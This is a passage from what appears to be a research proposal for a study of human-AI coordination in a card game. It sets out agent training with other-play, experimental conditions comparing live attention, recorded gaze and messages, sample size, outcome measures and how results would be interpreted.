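The agents would need training on this version of the game, with other-play and a loss that teaches them to use their partner's signal. The message agents should have the same network and equivalent training. Training eight agents of each kind in separate runs would keep one unusually good or bad agent from determining the result. If agents can't beat 33% with live attention in cross-play, there is no point in recruiting people yet.

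The experiment should also test whether knowing that the focus is shared matters. Researchers would tell half the participants that the agent can see where they look, and tell the others only what the marker on the screen means. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between these groups takes 64 people in each, or 128 in total. That is more than enough to compare the four conditions, since every participant plays all of them.

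The main outcome is how often both partners choose the good card, and ratings of the agent are secondary. If pairs do no better with live attention than with recorded gaze, that would count against the mechanism, because the agent's access to the person's attention would not have helped them.

Two other results would narrow the claim. If messages worked as well as live attention, the benefit would come from exchanging choices, and gaze would be just a convenient way to do it. The researchers should decide in advance what counts as equal, such as a gap of less than five percentage points, because a non-significant difference wouldn't be enough to show this. If people did equally well without being told that the agent could see their gaze, two-way gaze following might be enough to produce the benefit. Some people would probably work out from the way the marker moved that the agent could see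 their gaze, so the researchers should ask everyone at the end whether the agent had seemed to respond to their eyes.
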